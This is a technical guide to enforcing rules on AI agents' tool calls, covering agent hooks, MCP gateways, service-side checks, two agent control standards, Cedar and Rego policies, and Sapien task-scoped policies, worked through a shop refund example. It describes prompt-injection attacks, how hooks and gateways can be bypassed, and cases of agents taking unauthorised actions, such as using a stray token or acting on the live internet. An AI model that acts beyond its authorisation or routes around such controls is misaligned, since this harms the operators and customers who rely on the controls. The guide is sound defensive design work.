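| Who maintains it | Whoever runs the agent, often each engineer | A central platform or security team | The team or outside company that owns the service |
| If an attacker controls the agent's process | The attacker can skip the check | The check still runs on whatever the attacker sends | The check still runs on whatever the attacker sends |

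### A hook in the agent's program

A hook is a point where a program pauses to call other code. Claude Code has one before each tool call. GitHub's *Pre-tool use hook* describes a similar hook for agents built with its Copilot software. That hook can also change a call's arguments or keep a tool's output out of the conversation.

Keycard uses Claude Code's hook to enforce its own rules:

1. An engineer starts the agent with the command `keycard run claude`. Keycard's program downloads that engineer's rules and checks that nobody has altered them.
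2. Before each shell command, file edit or call to a remote tool, Claude Code passes the call to the hook.
3. Keycard's program evaluates the call on the engineer's machine and returns permit, prompt or deny, with deny as the default.
4. Claude Code follows the verdict without consulting its own permission settings, so the option that normally skips its prompts has no effect.

If the program can't download the rules and has no saved copy, it denies every call, according to Keycard.

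In an example from Keycard's *Control Tool Calls*, an engineer asks the agent to delete a dashboard from Datadog, a monitoring service. The hook blocks the deletion. The engineer then tells the agent to change the policy to require approval for deletions. The agent drafts the change, and the engineer reviews and accepts it. On the next attempt, a prompt shows the exact command.

Letting the model draft the rules that limit it is convenient, but hidden text could lead it to draft a broader rule than the engineer wanted, and an engineer who skims the draft might accept it. Engineers can also loosen their own rules beyond Keycard's defaults. Keycard records every change and says it is working on company-wide rules that individual users can only tighten.

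Keycard's two guides differ on when a policy change takes effect. *Control Tool Calls* states that it applies to the next call, while *Platform-Managed Policy* states that each session keeps the rules it started with. A company that needs to withdraw a permission quickly should assume the old rules still apply and restart the session.

The hook's main advantage is that it covers commands run on the machine itself. In the PocketOS case, the agent used a token from a file to contact the hosting company. A gateway in front of PocketOS's own tools would probably not have received that request, but a hook would have received the command before it ran.

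The hook's main weakness is that it depends on the program it is supposed to control. Keycard keeps the rules and the decision outside Claude Code, but Claude Code still has to call the hook and follow the decision. An attacker who takes over the process can run commands without doing either. Developers can also turn off the hook on their own machines. Keycard's *Govern a coding agent*, which covers a related product for giving agents narrower credentials, calls local control "a guardrail rather than a boundary" for the same reason.

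### MCP and the gateway

Most gateways for agents rely on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed for connecting agents to tools. A company that offers tools runs an MCP server, which lists the tools for connected agents and runs the ones they call. *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* (Montenegro, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also support MCP and that companies have adopted it widely.

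An MCP tool call is a short message in JSON-RPC, a common format for asking another program to run a function. For the shop's $18.50 refund, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order": 1047, "cents": 1850, "card": "card-31" }
  }
}
```

Every MCP call has the tool's name and arguments in the same places, so one gateway can check calls to many different tools. AWS's gateway, part of its AgentCore platform for running agents, can also turn a company's existing functions and interfaces into MCP tools available at a single address.

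In AWS's tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a developer connects a refund function to the gateway and writes one rule, in the policy language Cedar, that permits refunds below $1,000. The gateway allows a test refund of $500 and refuses one of $2,000. It denies calls by default, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it.

For the shop, this rule would block the $4,900 refund but allow a $999 refund on a $64 order. The tutorial's tool doesn't take an order number. AgentCore's rules can use the user's identity and the tool's arguments, but the amount already refunded is in the shop's database. The shop would have to supply that amount to the gateway or enforce the cap somewhere else.

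Two settings can leave the gateway open. In AWS's `LOG_ONLY` mode, the gateway records each verdict but doesn't enforce it, which is useful for testing a rule but dangerous if someone forgets to switch modes. The tutorial also turns off the login check for incoming requests to keep the exercise simple, though AWS tells developers to use one in production. Without it, anyone who can reach the gateway's address can request a refund of up to $999.

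A gateway also has to follow MCP's token rules, which require a server to reject tokens issued for another recipient and forbid it from passing on the token it received. Cerbos' *What is an MCP gateway* warns that a proxy that simply forwards tokens can become a confused deputy.

An attacker who takes over the agent's process cannot reach the gateway's rules, because they are on another system. The attacker can still send any call the rules permit, as often as the rules allow.

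### The downstream service

The shop's refund service has the order record, so it can check the cap and record the refund in one database operation. Its check also applies to refunds from Dana's screen and from any other program that uses the service.

Keycard offers a software kit for building its per-call access check into a tool. Only administrators can change the rules for this check, and users cannot influence them from inside an agent session, unlike the rules for Keycard's local hook.

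The service has less information about the task. If it receives a call to refund $64.00 to the original card, it can't detect that the customer asked for only $18.50 unless the application code sends a record of the customer's request. It also lacks information about what the agent has just done in other systems.

A company can add checks only to services it controls. The shop can't install a policy engine at its payment provider, just as PocketOS couldn't add a confirmation step to Railway's interface.

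### One gateway or an engine in every service

A gateway lets a company write rules and collect logs in one place. Ping Identity's *Securing MCP Servers with Ping's MCP Gateway* describes the alternative, in which each MCP server has its own login code, permission checks and logging, and developers copy that code from one server to the next. If the copied code has a flaw, they have to fix every copy. Ping Identity has an interest in this argument because it sells a gateway, but the maintenance problem is real.

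Michael Schwartz, the founder of the identity software company Gluu, argued at a 2026 conference on MCP in New York that a gateway gives too little protection, because enforcing security only there implies trusting all the traffic beyond it (Biometric Update, *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*). That conflicts with zero trust, the principle that a system should check a request wherever it comes from.

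In Schwartz's slides, *Golem to Murderbot* (2026), a call passes from the gateway to an MCP server and can then go through another gateway to several small services, each with its own data. He wants a policy engine, which he calls a "Governor Module", in every service. The name comes from the device that controls a security robot in Martha Wells's *Murderbot* books.

Suppose the shop's gateway allows the $18.50 refund and passes it to an MCP server, which calls the refund service. A bug causes the MCP server to misread 1,850 cents as 1,850 dollars. The refund service will pay $1,850 if it accepts everything that has passed the gateway, but its own check would reject the refund because the order cost $64. Cerbos, which sells authorization software, calls a verdict given only at the gateway and then trusted "a decision made too early", because the MCP server goes on to access other systems.

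Schwartz wants companies to manage policy centrally and keep it out of application code, so that developers don't have to copy rules between services and the rules stay consistent. Ping Identity also favours central control, and the two differ mainly over where the checks run. Schwartz has a commercial interest too, since his slides promote Cedarling, Gluu's engine for these checks.

When every service runs its own engine, each engine produces its own log of decisions, and Schwartz acknowledges that people would need more help to make use of all that data. If a refund passes through four services, someone investigating a complaint has to match up four decisions. The engines also need the same version of the rules. If the shop raises its approval threshold to $100 at the gateway but leaves it at $50 in the refund service, the gateway will let a $64 refund through without approval and the refund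 service will stop it.

The shop can avoid much of this by not repeating every rule. Its gateway can control which agents may use which tools, while its refund service enforces the cap, because it has the order records. Schwartz's argument is strongest for services that can do serious damage, like the refund service, and weaker for a service that only reports delivery times. For outside tools that the shop can't modify, the gateway and the agent's own program may be the only places for a check.

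### Two standards with the initials ACS

Agent programs have different hooks, so a company that uses several programs may have to connect its rules to each one separately. Two projects, both abbreviated ACS, were published within a week of each other in 2026 to solve this problem. They are the Agent Control Standard, which started at the security company Zenity and now belongs to OWASP, and Microsoft's Agent Control Specification.

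| | Agent Control Standard (OWASP) | Agent Control Specification (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|
| Published | May 27, 2026 | June 2, 2026 |
| When checks can run | Start and end of a session, user messages, tool calls and results, use of memory, document searches, launch of another agent, replies | Start and end of a session, user input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, final output |
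| What decides | A separate "Guardian Agent" | A policy engine that the agent's program calls |
| Verdicts | Permit, deny, modify, ask, defer | Allow, warn, deny, escalate; the version in Microsoft's toolkit adds transform |
| Software | Reference implementation still planned in June 2026 | Public preview, with kits for Python, Node.js, .NET and Rust |

#### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

When an agent is about to act, its program sends the details of the action to the Guardian Agent and waits for a verdict. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, writes that the standard defines the interface and leaves the implementation to each security vendor. A Guardian Agent could therefore be a set of fixed rules or a language model, and only the rules would give deterministic verdicts. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, helped found the standard.

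In a draft of the Agent Control Standard, the two programs begin with a handshake to establish which features each supports. They then exchange JSON-RPC messages, and each request carries an identifier, a timestamp and the version of the standard. Every implementation must cover the start and end of a session, incoming messages, tool calls, tool results and the agent's replies. Other features, such as tracking where data came from, are optional, but a Guardian Agent can reject a program that lacks one it requires.

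The "modify" verdict lets the Guardian Agent change a call instead of refusing it. OWASP's *Agent Observability Standard*, a separate document with a very similar design, gives an example in which an agent requests every field of every customer record. The guardian rewrites the query to return only the names and ID numbers of up to 100 customers. Changing a call works for reading data but is riskier for payments. If a guardian cut the $4,900 refund to the $64.00 cap, the shop would refund $45.50 more than the customer requested, so refusing the call is safer.

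#### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

Microsoft's version uses a manifest, a file that lists which rules apply at which points. In Microsoft's example, a company wants its email agent to write only to colleagues. The same manifest and rule block a message to an outsider whether the agent is written in Python or JavaScript.

For each check, the engine receives the point the agent has reached, the item to check (such as a call's arguments), and the surrounding facts. It can also receive information about the tool and "annotations", which are findings from other software, including language models. The engine is deterministic, but its decisions can still depend on a model's output through these annotations, for example if a shop refuses refunds whenever a model labels a ticket suspicious.

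Errors lead to a denial. If the verdict is to escalate and nobody has set up a way to ask a person, the Agent Governance Toolkit requires the agent's program to refuse the call.

#### Adoption

In June 2026, Montenegro reported that major agent frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, had no built-in support for the Agent Control Standard. The project's roadmap leaves extending MCP to support the deny and modify verdicts until version 3. The project's move from Zenity to OWASP, announced in September, doesn't show that anyone is using the standard.

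Microsoft also names KPMG, IBM and CrewAI, which makes an agent framework, as backers of the specification. KPMG describes taking part in a private preview, and IBM says its experience with the specification helped it build agents for clients. These testimonials are on Microsoft's own site, so they are weak evidence of how many working systems enforce the specification.

Montenegro, an analyst at Futurum Group, doubts that any single standard will win. Companies adopted MCP because they all benefit when agents and tools can communicate. Control over what agents may do is different because it helps a platform keep its customers. He cites the release of two incompatible standards six days apart as evidence. The timing alone doesn't prove much, since Microsoft had already run a private preview, so it was not simply reacting to its rival. Montenegro accepts that regulators could change the outcome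 by requiring a common standard.

Both standards rely on the agent's program to request a decision and enforce it. The component that decides may run on another machine, but an attacker who controls the agent's process can act without requesting a decision. A system that adopts either standard therefore still needs a check at the gateway or in the service.

### Routes around the gate

The gateway can check only the tool calls sent through it. If the shop's agent has a shell tool and an internet connection, and can read a stray payment key, it can contact the payment provider directly with one command, bypassing the gateway. In 2026 tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet without escaping their sandbox. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) explains that this happened because the agents could do more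 than their task authorised.

One way to close such a route is to make the tool reject requests that don't come through the gate. AWS's gateway can log in to an MCP server with a stored API key. If only the gateway has the key, a direct request from the agent fails. For limits that have to withstand a determined user, Keycard similarly advises putting the resource behind something that requires a Keycard credential, so that turning off the local control doesn't give access to it.

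The other way is to block the connection. The shop's agent needs to reach only its model provider and the gateway, so a firewall can refuse everything else. The shop can test this by trying to contact the payment provider from the agent's machine.

On AWS, developers have to set up this kind of restriction themselves. By default, an agent's traffic to other AWS services goes over the public internet. If the developer connects the agent to the company's private network instead, firewall rules called security groups control what it can reach. The network security company Aviatrix says its firewall can't monitor an agent created outside the private network, so its recommended design makes AWS reject any request to create one there. Google's cloud platform offers a gateway mode for agents' outgoing traffic, called "Agent-to-Anywhere".

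Rules about tools don't automatically translate into rules about networks. A manifest for Microsoft's specification might name the tool `send_email` but not the server it contacts. According to Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification*, the operator has to supply a list that matches tools to servers, or have a gateway inspect the traffic. An outdated list could block a legitimate tool or leave an unused route open.

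Network limits are also less precise than a gate. A firewall that allows connections to a service may not distinguish a harmless request from a harmful one, and the attack on Claude Cowork sent files through an address that the product had to allow. This imprecision matters more for a coding agent than for the shop's support agent, because a coding agent may need to download software, read documentation and use several code repositories. Its operator has to allow more connections and rely more on the local hook and on credentials with few permissions.

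## Rules over arguments and the languages they are written in

A rule for `issue_refund` can check anything from the type of one argument to the shop's record of the order. Stronger checks stop more bad calls but need more information.

### Argument checks from weak to strong

Suppose the shop's refund tool also takes a list of the returned items, with an amount for each.

| Check | Rule | A bad call it stops | A bad call it allows |
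|---|---|---|---|
| Type | The amount is a whole number of cents | An amount written as "everything" | $4,900 |
| Range | The amount is between 1 cent and $500 | $4,900, or a negative amount | $400 on a $64 order |
| Allowed list | The card is one of the customer's saved cards | A refund to an attacker's card | A refund to a saved card that didn't pay for the order |
| Relation between fields | The item amounts add up to the total | Items worth $18.50 with a total of $64.00 | Invented item amounts that add up correctly |
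| Relation to database state | The customer owns the order, the card paid for it, and all refunds together stay within the price | $400 on a $64 order, or a refund on someone else's order | The full $64.00 when the customer asked for $18.50 |

The last call can pass every check in the table and is wrong only because the customer asked for less.

A check on format alone would have let through about two-thirds of the 1,702 calls that Sankar and colleagues' gate stopped in tests of customer-service agents running on fairly small models. Of the 1,702, 551 didn't fit the agent's tool interface, nearly all because telecom agents tried to use tools on the customer's own device. There were 572 calls that lacked authority, usually because the customer hadn't confirmed a change or didn't own the record. In 411 cases the agent had skipped an earlier step, such as looking up a flight before cancelling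 it, and 313 calls broke an outright prohibition. Some calls fell into several groups.

Code can sometimes also work out the correct call. Sankar and colleagues later replayed 252 denials caused by bad argument values and used a program to search for a small change that would satisfy the rules. It found one in 88 cases, typically in 2 milliseconds, and 64 of these changes sent a refund back to the original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have completed more tasks with them.

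### A refund policy in Cedar

Developers can write these checks in ordinary code, but programmers then easily drop a "not" or nest the conditions wrongly, and auditors have to read the application to find out who may do what (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon, keeps the rules in policies separate from the application code.

According to Cedar's documentation, every request has four parts. For the shop's refund, they could be:

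- **Principal** (who is acting): the support agent.
- **Action**: `issue_refund`.
- **Resource** (what the action affects): order 1047, with its owner, price, card and earlier refunds from the shop's database.
- **Context** (other facts about the request): the amount and card from the tool call, the customer from the login session, and Dana's approval if she has given it.

Suppose the shop has raised its approval threshold from $50 to $200 so that Dana gets fewer prompts. Its policy could look like this, with all amounts in cents:

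```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
)
when {
  resource.owner == context.customer &&
  resource.card == context.card &&
  context.cents > 0 &&
  resource.refunded + context.cents <= resource.paid
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when { resource.refunded + context.cents > 20000 }
unless { context has approved && context.approved };
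```

The `permit` policy allows a refund only if the customer owns the order, the money goes to the original card, and total refunds stay within the amount paid. The `forbid` policy blocks a refund that would bring the total above $200 unless someone has approved it.

Cedar denies a request unless at least one `permit` applies, and any `forbid` that applies overrides every `permit`. It therefore allows the $18.50 refund and denies the $4,900 one, which fails the `permit` and also triggers the `forbid`. But because the threshold is higher, if hidden text leads the model to refund the full $64.00, the refund now goes through without Dana seeing it.

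Amazon's hosted service couldn't run this policy as written, because AWS doesn't let the service's rules read the order record. The shop would have to run the open-source engine itself and supply the record with each request.

#### Getting from "deny" to "ask a person"

Cedar returns only allow or deny, so application code has to turn some denials into a question for Dana. If the agent proposes a $230 refund on a $260 order, the `forbid` applies and Cedar reports it as the reason. But Cedar would report the same reason for a $230 refund on a $64 order, because it doesn't report failed permits when a `forbid` applies.

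The code can tell these cases apart by evaluating the request again with `approved` set to true, without running the refund. It asks Dana for approval only if Cedar would then allow the refund, and otherwise rejects it.

#### Errors in a policy

Cedar skips any policy that produces an error. This is safe for a `permit` because if the order's price is missing, the `permit` can't apply and Cedar denies the refund.

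In a `forbid`, the same behaviour can let a bad call through. Suppose a developer leaves out the test `context has approved`, and the application omits that field when nobody has approved the refund. Cedar can't read the missing field, so it skips the `forbid` and allows the $230 refund without approval. Cedar's validator, which checks policies against a description of the application's data, catches this mistake if the description marks the field as optional. The shop could also require approval in the `permit`, but another `permit`, perhaps added later for a different purpose, might allow large refunds without approval.

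Cedar's designers considered denying every request when any policy fails. They decided against it because an application that had worked well with 100 policies could stop completely when someone added a faulty 101st. The gate built by Sankar and colleagues does refuse the call in that case. Refusing seems better for refunds, because they can wait. Cedar reports errors alongside its decision, so the shop can still use Cedar and have application code refuse any refund that produces an error.

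#### Automatic analysis

Cedar has no general loops, and a policy can't contact a database or change anything. Evaluation therefore always ends, and the order of the policies doesn't matter. The same limits mean Cedar can't count an agent's refunds over the past hour, so the application has to count them and supply the number.

These limits also allow policies to be analysed automatically. Cedar can translate policies into logical formulas for a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes the translation as sound, complete and decidable, meaning that the solver doesn't miss a real difference between two policies or report a false one, and can always reach an answer in principle.

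For example, a developer might simplify the shop's `forbid` so that it tests only the new refund instead of the total. The solver could return an order on which the shop has already refunded $150 and the agent proposes another $100. The old policy requires approval for the second refund, but the new one doesn't. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, translating and solving such questions took 75 milliseconds on average.

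AWS uses automated reasoning to flag policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. People still have to decide what a policy should allow, because a solver can show that two versions differ but not which one the organization wanted.

The engine can also contain mistakes. Amazon's engineers wrote a second version of Cedar in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and found nearly two dozen bugs by comparing the two versions on randomly generated inputs.

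### Rego and logic programming

Open Policy Agent, another open-source engine, uses a language called Rego. It is based on Datalog, in which an author states which conclusions follow from which facts. In Datalog, the shop's approval rule could be:

```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), TotalAbove200(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

This means the gate denies action `a` if it is a refund, takes the total above $200, and has no approval. Datalog rules can also refer to themselves, which lets them follow chains of any length, such as chains of managers or of earlier events that influenced a call.

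Rego can express more than Cedar, such as more complex searches through text and data. But it has no built-in meaning for "allow" or "deny", so policy authors define their own, and later readers have to work out what they meant. Its speed is also harder to predict. Rego extends Datalog, and no general method can decide whether two Datalog programs are equivalent.

Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar and Rego on a model of shared folders and documents. With 5 each of users, groups, folders and documents, the median decision took 4 microseconds in Cedar and 76 in Rego. With 50 of each, it took 5 microseconds in Cedar and 676 in Rego. The test came from Cedar's developers, used versions that are now old, and depended on following chains of group membership, which Cedar supports directly. Rego does much better if the application works out those chains beforehand.

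*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a Datalog gate that also tracks how events in an agent's work depend on one another. With 32 agents running at once, a decision took a median of 0.19 milliseconds on the server and 0.72 milliseconds as measured from the agent's program. The model takes far longer than that to write the call, so the shop has little reason to choose a language for its latency. Cedar's analysis tools and fixed rules for combining policies are better reasons to prefer it for refunds, while a company whose rules have to follow long chains may need Datalog.

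### What determinism provides

A deterministic engine makes tests repeatable. If a saved test starts to fail, the shop knows that a rule, a fact or the engine has changed. An auditor who has the logged facts and the policy version can also rerun a disputed decision and get the same verdict.

Cedar resists persuasion because it only compares values. Repeatability alone would not be enough, since a perfectly repeatable language model could still follow instructions in a ticket, and an attacker who found wording that worked could then use it every time.

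Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a design decision record for its Agent Governance Toolkit, excludes language models from allow-or-deny decisions. Microsoft wants decisions that developers can test and auditors can explain, and that stay safe when something fails. It argues that these decisions shouldn't depend on "model mood, prompt quality, or external inference availability", and adds that model-based guards take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Microsoft accepts that its rules then can't make subtle judgements about open text. People have to make those judgements elsewhere, such as when drafting a policy or reviewing trial results.

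A deterministic engine enforces a wrong rule as consistently as a correct one. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds may be "$500 or less", but the policy tests whether the amount is less than 500, so it will refuse every refund of exactly $500.

Another example fails to block requests that it should. In an AWS tutorial republished as HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a clinic's agent may show appointment slots only between 9 am and 9 pm. The rule blocks requests when the hour is below 9 or above 21, so it doesn't block one at 9:30 pm, when the hour is still 21. The tutorial tests the rule only at 2 pm and 3 am, when it works as expected. Tests just below, at and just above each limit would catch both errors. An attacker can rely on such an error until someone finds and corrects it, but a single correction fixes every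 later decision.

### Rules, heuristics and a model compared

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested three ways of applying a security policy to the same facts:

- Logic rules, from which a solver derives a verdict.
- A heuristic, written in ordinary Python with risk scores, thresholds and hand-coded checks.
- A language model, gpt-oss-120b, with the policy in its prompt and its randomness setting at zero.

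In the first test, each evaluator decided whether to admit 16 tools. Eight were harmless, and eight were malicious variants that kept the original descriptions but did something extra, such as sending documents to an outsider. The evaluators received progressively more evidence about each tool. The table shows how many of the 16 decisions were correct, counting admission with restrictions as admission.

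| Evidence | Logic rules | Heuristic | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's description | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Also the tool's requests to the operating system | 81% | 81% | 63% |
| Also its observed effects in a trial run | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Also its source code | 81% | 69% | 81% |

The model did worse than the others with little evidence but matched the logic rules once it had details of a trial run. When it also had the source code, it beat the heuristic, which rejected all eight malicious tools but also five of the harmless ones. The logic rules and the model each rejected seven malicious tools and two harmless ones. More evidence didn't always help, because source code also reveals powerful functions that harmless tools need.

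The second test was closer to the shop's problem. The evaluators had to allow or block tool use in 20 scenarios, 12 with a single action and 8 with several steps. All three got every scenario right. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the explicit rules from the model's prompt but kept the facts, its accuracy fell to 75%. It blocked four acceptable scenarios and allowed a harmful one. The heuristic's accuracy fell to 80% without its rules for combinations of actions, because it allowed four harmful workflows.

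On this evidence, having a complete policy mattered more than whether the solver or the model applied it. But the test was small, and Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules. The model also received prepared facts instead of an attacker's text, so its perfect score is little evidence of how well it would resist a misleading ticket. The model used about 2,700 input tokens and 590 output tokens per decision, while the solver's running cost was negligible. If both get the same answers, the shop has good reason to use the solver.

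### Commands, queries and addresses with many spellings

The refund tool is easy to check because it has only a few arguments with clear meanings. A shell command or database query is harder to check because it is a small program, and many programs can do the same thing. Two differently worded queries can delete the same records, and a file or website can have several valid addresses. A rule that looks for particular words will miss some versions of an action and block harmless text that contains those words.

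*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this problem in AgentTrust, a program whose 174 rules search the text of a proposed action for patterns. The rules missed 13.4% of 560 actions that should have been blocked. They missed 52.9% in the subset covering areas they didn't target, such as cloud administration. The misses happened because the actions were unfamiliar, not because an attacker was trying to evade the rules.

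Models can outperform rules when the danger depends on what an action means. *AgentTrust* (June 2026) reports 48.1% accuracy for the rules and 83.6% to 85.2% for four model judges on a collection made up mostly of such attacks.

Rules and models also tend to make different mistakes. In Yang's test, one model judge missed 10.5% of the harmful actions, but the rules and that judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% still missed 5.2% together, so a second model added less than the rules did. Yang warns that these figures don't apply to an attacker who studies the defences, because the attacker can look for actions that get past both.

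Adding a model to review actions can cause delays and more false alarms. An earlier paper, also called *AgentTrust* (2026), tested the rules on 630 actions and then added a model to review everything they hadn't blocked. The share of harmful actions missed fell from 6.4% to 0.3%, but the share of harmless actions wrongly flagged rose from 2.1% to 4.8%. The rules took about 2 milliseconds, while each model review took about 1.6 seconds. The June paper found a better balance by letting the model intervene only when its confidence was high. That version missed 0.9% of harmful actions and wrongly flagged no more harmless ones than the rules alone.

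#### Combining rules with a model

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which concerns models that grade agents' work, proposes that "a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM approval, never the reverse." If the shop follows this principle, a model can send a suspicious refund to Dana but can't release one that the rules deny. An attacker who fools the model can then get only what the rules allow.

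The shop still has to decide which conditions need a model. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline in microseconds by comparing two dates, while a model would take seconds. Deciding whether a conflict is "material" requires judgement.

*Sapien* (2026) supports this division with a policy language that lets policy writers give a single free-text condition to a model and leave the rest to rules. The shop might have the model judge whether a complaint describes damage, while code checks the order, the card and the amount. The verdict would then depend partly on a model, as with the annotations in Microsoft's specification.

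#### Narrow tools

The most reliable remedy is to avoid open-ended tools. The shop's `lookup_order` takes an order number, and ordinary code writes the database query, so no rule has to parse a query written by the model. The drawback is that the shop's agent can't answer a question about sales trends until a developer writes a tool for it. This limits a coding agent more, because its users often need commands that nobody planned for.

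#### Parsing before matching

If an agent needs an open-ended tool, the gate can parse each request before applying any rules. For a web address, it would extract the server name and compare the whole name with a list of permitted servers. For a database query, it would identify the operation and the tables, and refuse anything it couldn't interpret.

*Faramesh* (2026) converts each action into a standard form before checking it. This typically adds little time compared with running the action, and the gate can reuse an earlier verdict for an identical form if the policy and the relevant facts haven't changed. The gate and the tool still have to interpret the request the same way, and parsing can't reveal everything a script will do.

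Rules about commands can also be too strict. *AgentWall* (2026) checks shell commands, database queries and file access on a user's own machine, taking about 0.2 milliseconds per decision. In one of its tests, the gate blocked the deletion of a temporary folder, although the expected verdict was to ask the user.

#### Sandboxes and read-only access

A sandbox or a read-only database account limits what a command can do regardless of how it is written, so the gate doesn't have to detect every harmful version.

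Palumbo and colleagues consider sandboxes too coarse for many tasks. A sandbox that blocks all outside email, for example, also blocks the messages customers are waiting for.

An experiment by Sankar and colleagues shows how much strict limits can reduce an agent's usefulness. They let agents read customers' records but not change anything, and their gate also refused shell commands and other tools whose effects it couldn't determine. The success rate of direct prompt injection fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Much of that loss came from tasks that required changes. In telecom, where few tasks did, completion stayed at about 75%. A shop that applied the same limits couldn't issue refunds, so it would need to permit the specific changes its agent has to make.

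#### Free text

None of these remedies works well for the body of an email. A rule can check the recipient and block attachments, but it can't reliably detect a false promise in the message. The gate built by Sankar and colleagues checks only tool calls. In customer-service and travel tests, attacks whose harm was in the agent's reply succeeded 30.2% of the time with the gate and 41.0% without it.

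The shop can use fixed templates for messages with financial consequences. For a refund confirmation, code would copy the order number and amount from the payment receipt, and the model would only choose which template to send. Replies would be less personal, and someone would still have to answer questions that no template covers.

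## Checking a call against what the user asked for

If a customer asks for $18.50 back, the shop's general rules would still allow a refund of the full $64.00 or a refund on another of that customer's orders. Only the customer's request shows that these calls are wrong.

A rule engine compares values and can't interpret what a user meant, so the request first has to be turned into a record of intent, with fields such as an order number and an amount. The engine can then compare each call with that record.

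### Three ways to record intent

The developer can fix the agent's purpose in advance. An agent that only reports delivery dates never needs to pay anyone, so its rules can forbid refunds. This works less well for an agent with many jobs, such as *Sapien*'s example of a personal assistant that can send money. The assistant should make a payment when the user says "refund the person who sent me money last week", but a payment would be theft if the user had only asked for a summary of the inbox. A fixed rule has to allow payments in both cases or in neither. The shop has a smaller version of this problem, because its agent's purpose covers refunds in general but doesn't specify which refund this customer wants.

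The user can also supply the record by filling in a form. The customer picks order 1047 and the broken mug, the page shows $18.50, and code stores both values for the gate. No model handles the record, so misleading text can't change it. But a form covers only the requests its developer expected, and many customers will just write an email. In those cases, trusted code can show the customer what the agent is about to do and ask for confirmation. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a browser agent that is meant to pause for the user before it completes a purchase or sends a message. However, frequent confirmations bring back approval fatigue.

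The third way is a task-scoped policy, a set of rules made for one task and dropped when the task ends. A model writes the policy from the user's request before the agent reads any emails, web pages or tool results, and ordinary code then enforces it. This approach can handle requests that nobody planned for, but it relies on the model to interpret them correctly.

*Agenra* has the application check a structured version of the request before the agent starts, and stores a fingerprint of that version for auditors. Auditors can use the fingerprint to confirm which version the application used, but not whether it matched what the user asked for. Any record of a request can omit a requirement, and the gate can't enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy.

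### How Sapien writes and enforces a policy

Researchers at Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst published *Sapien* in October 2026. Its policy generator is a language model that receives the user's request and the tools' documentation, including the fields each tool returns. The first call drafts the policy with an explanation. A second call checks the draft for faults, such as invalid syntax or a missing tool for reading data, and writes the final version.

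The policy is a kind of regular expression. Programmers normally use regular expressions to describe patterns in text, but Sapien uses them to describe permitted sequences of tool calls. The main elements are:

| Element | What it permits or does | Use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | One call after another | Look up an order, then refund it |
| Choice | One of several calls | Refund the order or issue store credit |
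| Repetition | The same call several times | Look up any number of orders |
| Shuffle | Two subtasks with their steps mixed in any order | Handle a refund and a delivery question together |
| Variable | Saves a call's arguments and result | Keep the order's record for later checks |
| Predicate | Tests an argument with a short Python function | Compare the refund card with the saved record |
| Deferred part | Leaves a gap that the generator fills after the agent reads a source named in the request | Process the refunds on a list |

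The free-text conditions that Sapien leaves to a model are predicates too, each with a yes-or-no answer.

Sapien turns the policy into an automaton, which is a set of stages connected by permitted calls. As the agent works, the engine tracks the current stage and the saved values. Sometimes a call fits more than one stage. If an agent has to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, its first inbox search could belong to either job. The engine keeps both possibilities and drops one when a later call fits only the other.

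The program that runs the agent calls the engine at three points:

1. When a request arrives, `init` generates and installs the policy.
2. Before each tool call, `can_advance` checks whether the call fits any of the current possibilities, and denies it if not.
3. After an allowed call finishes, `advance` saves the result and moves to the next stage.

The agent receives the policy at the start. After a denial, it also receives the name of the argument that failed and the code of the test. A hijacked agent learns more from this than it would from a short public reason.

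### A policy for one refund

Suppose the customer writes that the mug in order 1047 arrived broken and asks for the $18.50 back. In Sapien's notation, the policy could be:

```
lookup_order(order=1047)@found
. issue_refund(order=1047, cents=1850, card=PREDICATE(paying_card))
. send_email(to=PREDICATE(customer_address))

def paying_card(card):
    return card == found.result["card"]

def customer_address(address):
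    return address == found.result["email"]
```

The dots put the three calls in sequence, and `@found` saves the order's record. The order number and amount come from the customer's message. The card and email address come from the shop's database, because the generator doesn't have them when it writes the policy.

The same customer also has order 1031, which cost $45.00 and which they paid for with the same card. The shop's general rules and the task policy would treat these calls as follows:

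| Proposed refund | General rules | Task policy |
|---|---|---|
| $18.50 on order 1047 | Allow | Allow |
| $18.50 on order 1031 | Allow | Deny |
| $64.00 on order 1047 | Allow | Deny |
| A second $18.50 on order 1047 | Allow | Deny |
| $18.50 on order 1047 after Dana has already refunded $50.00 | Deny | Allow |
| $4,900 to a new card | Deny | Deny |

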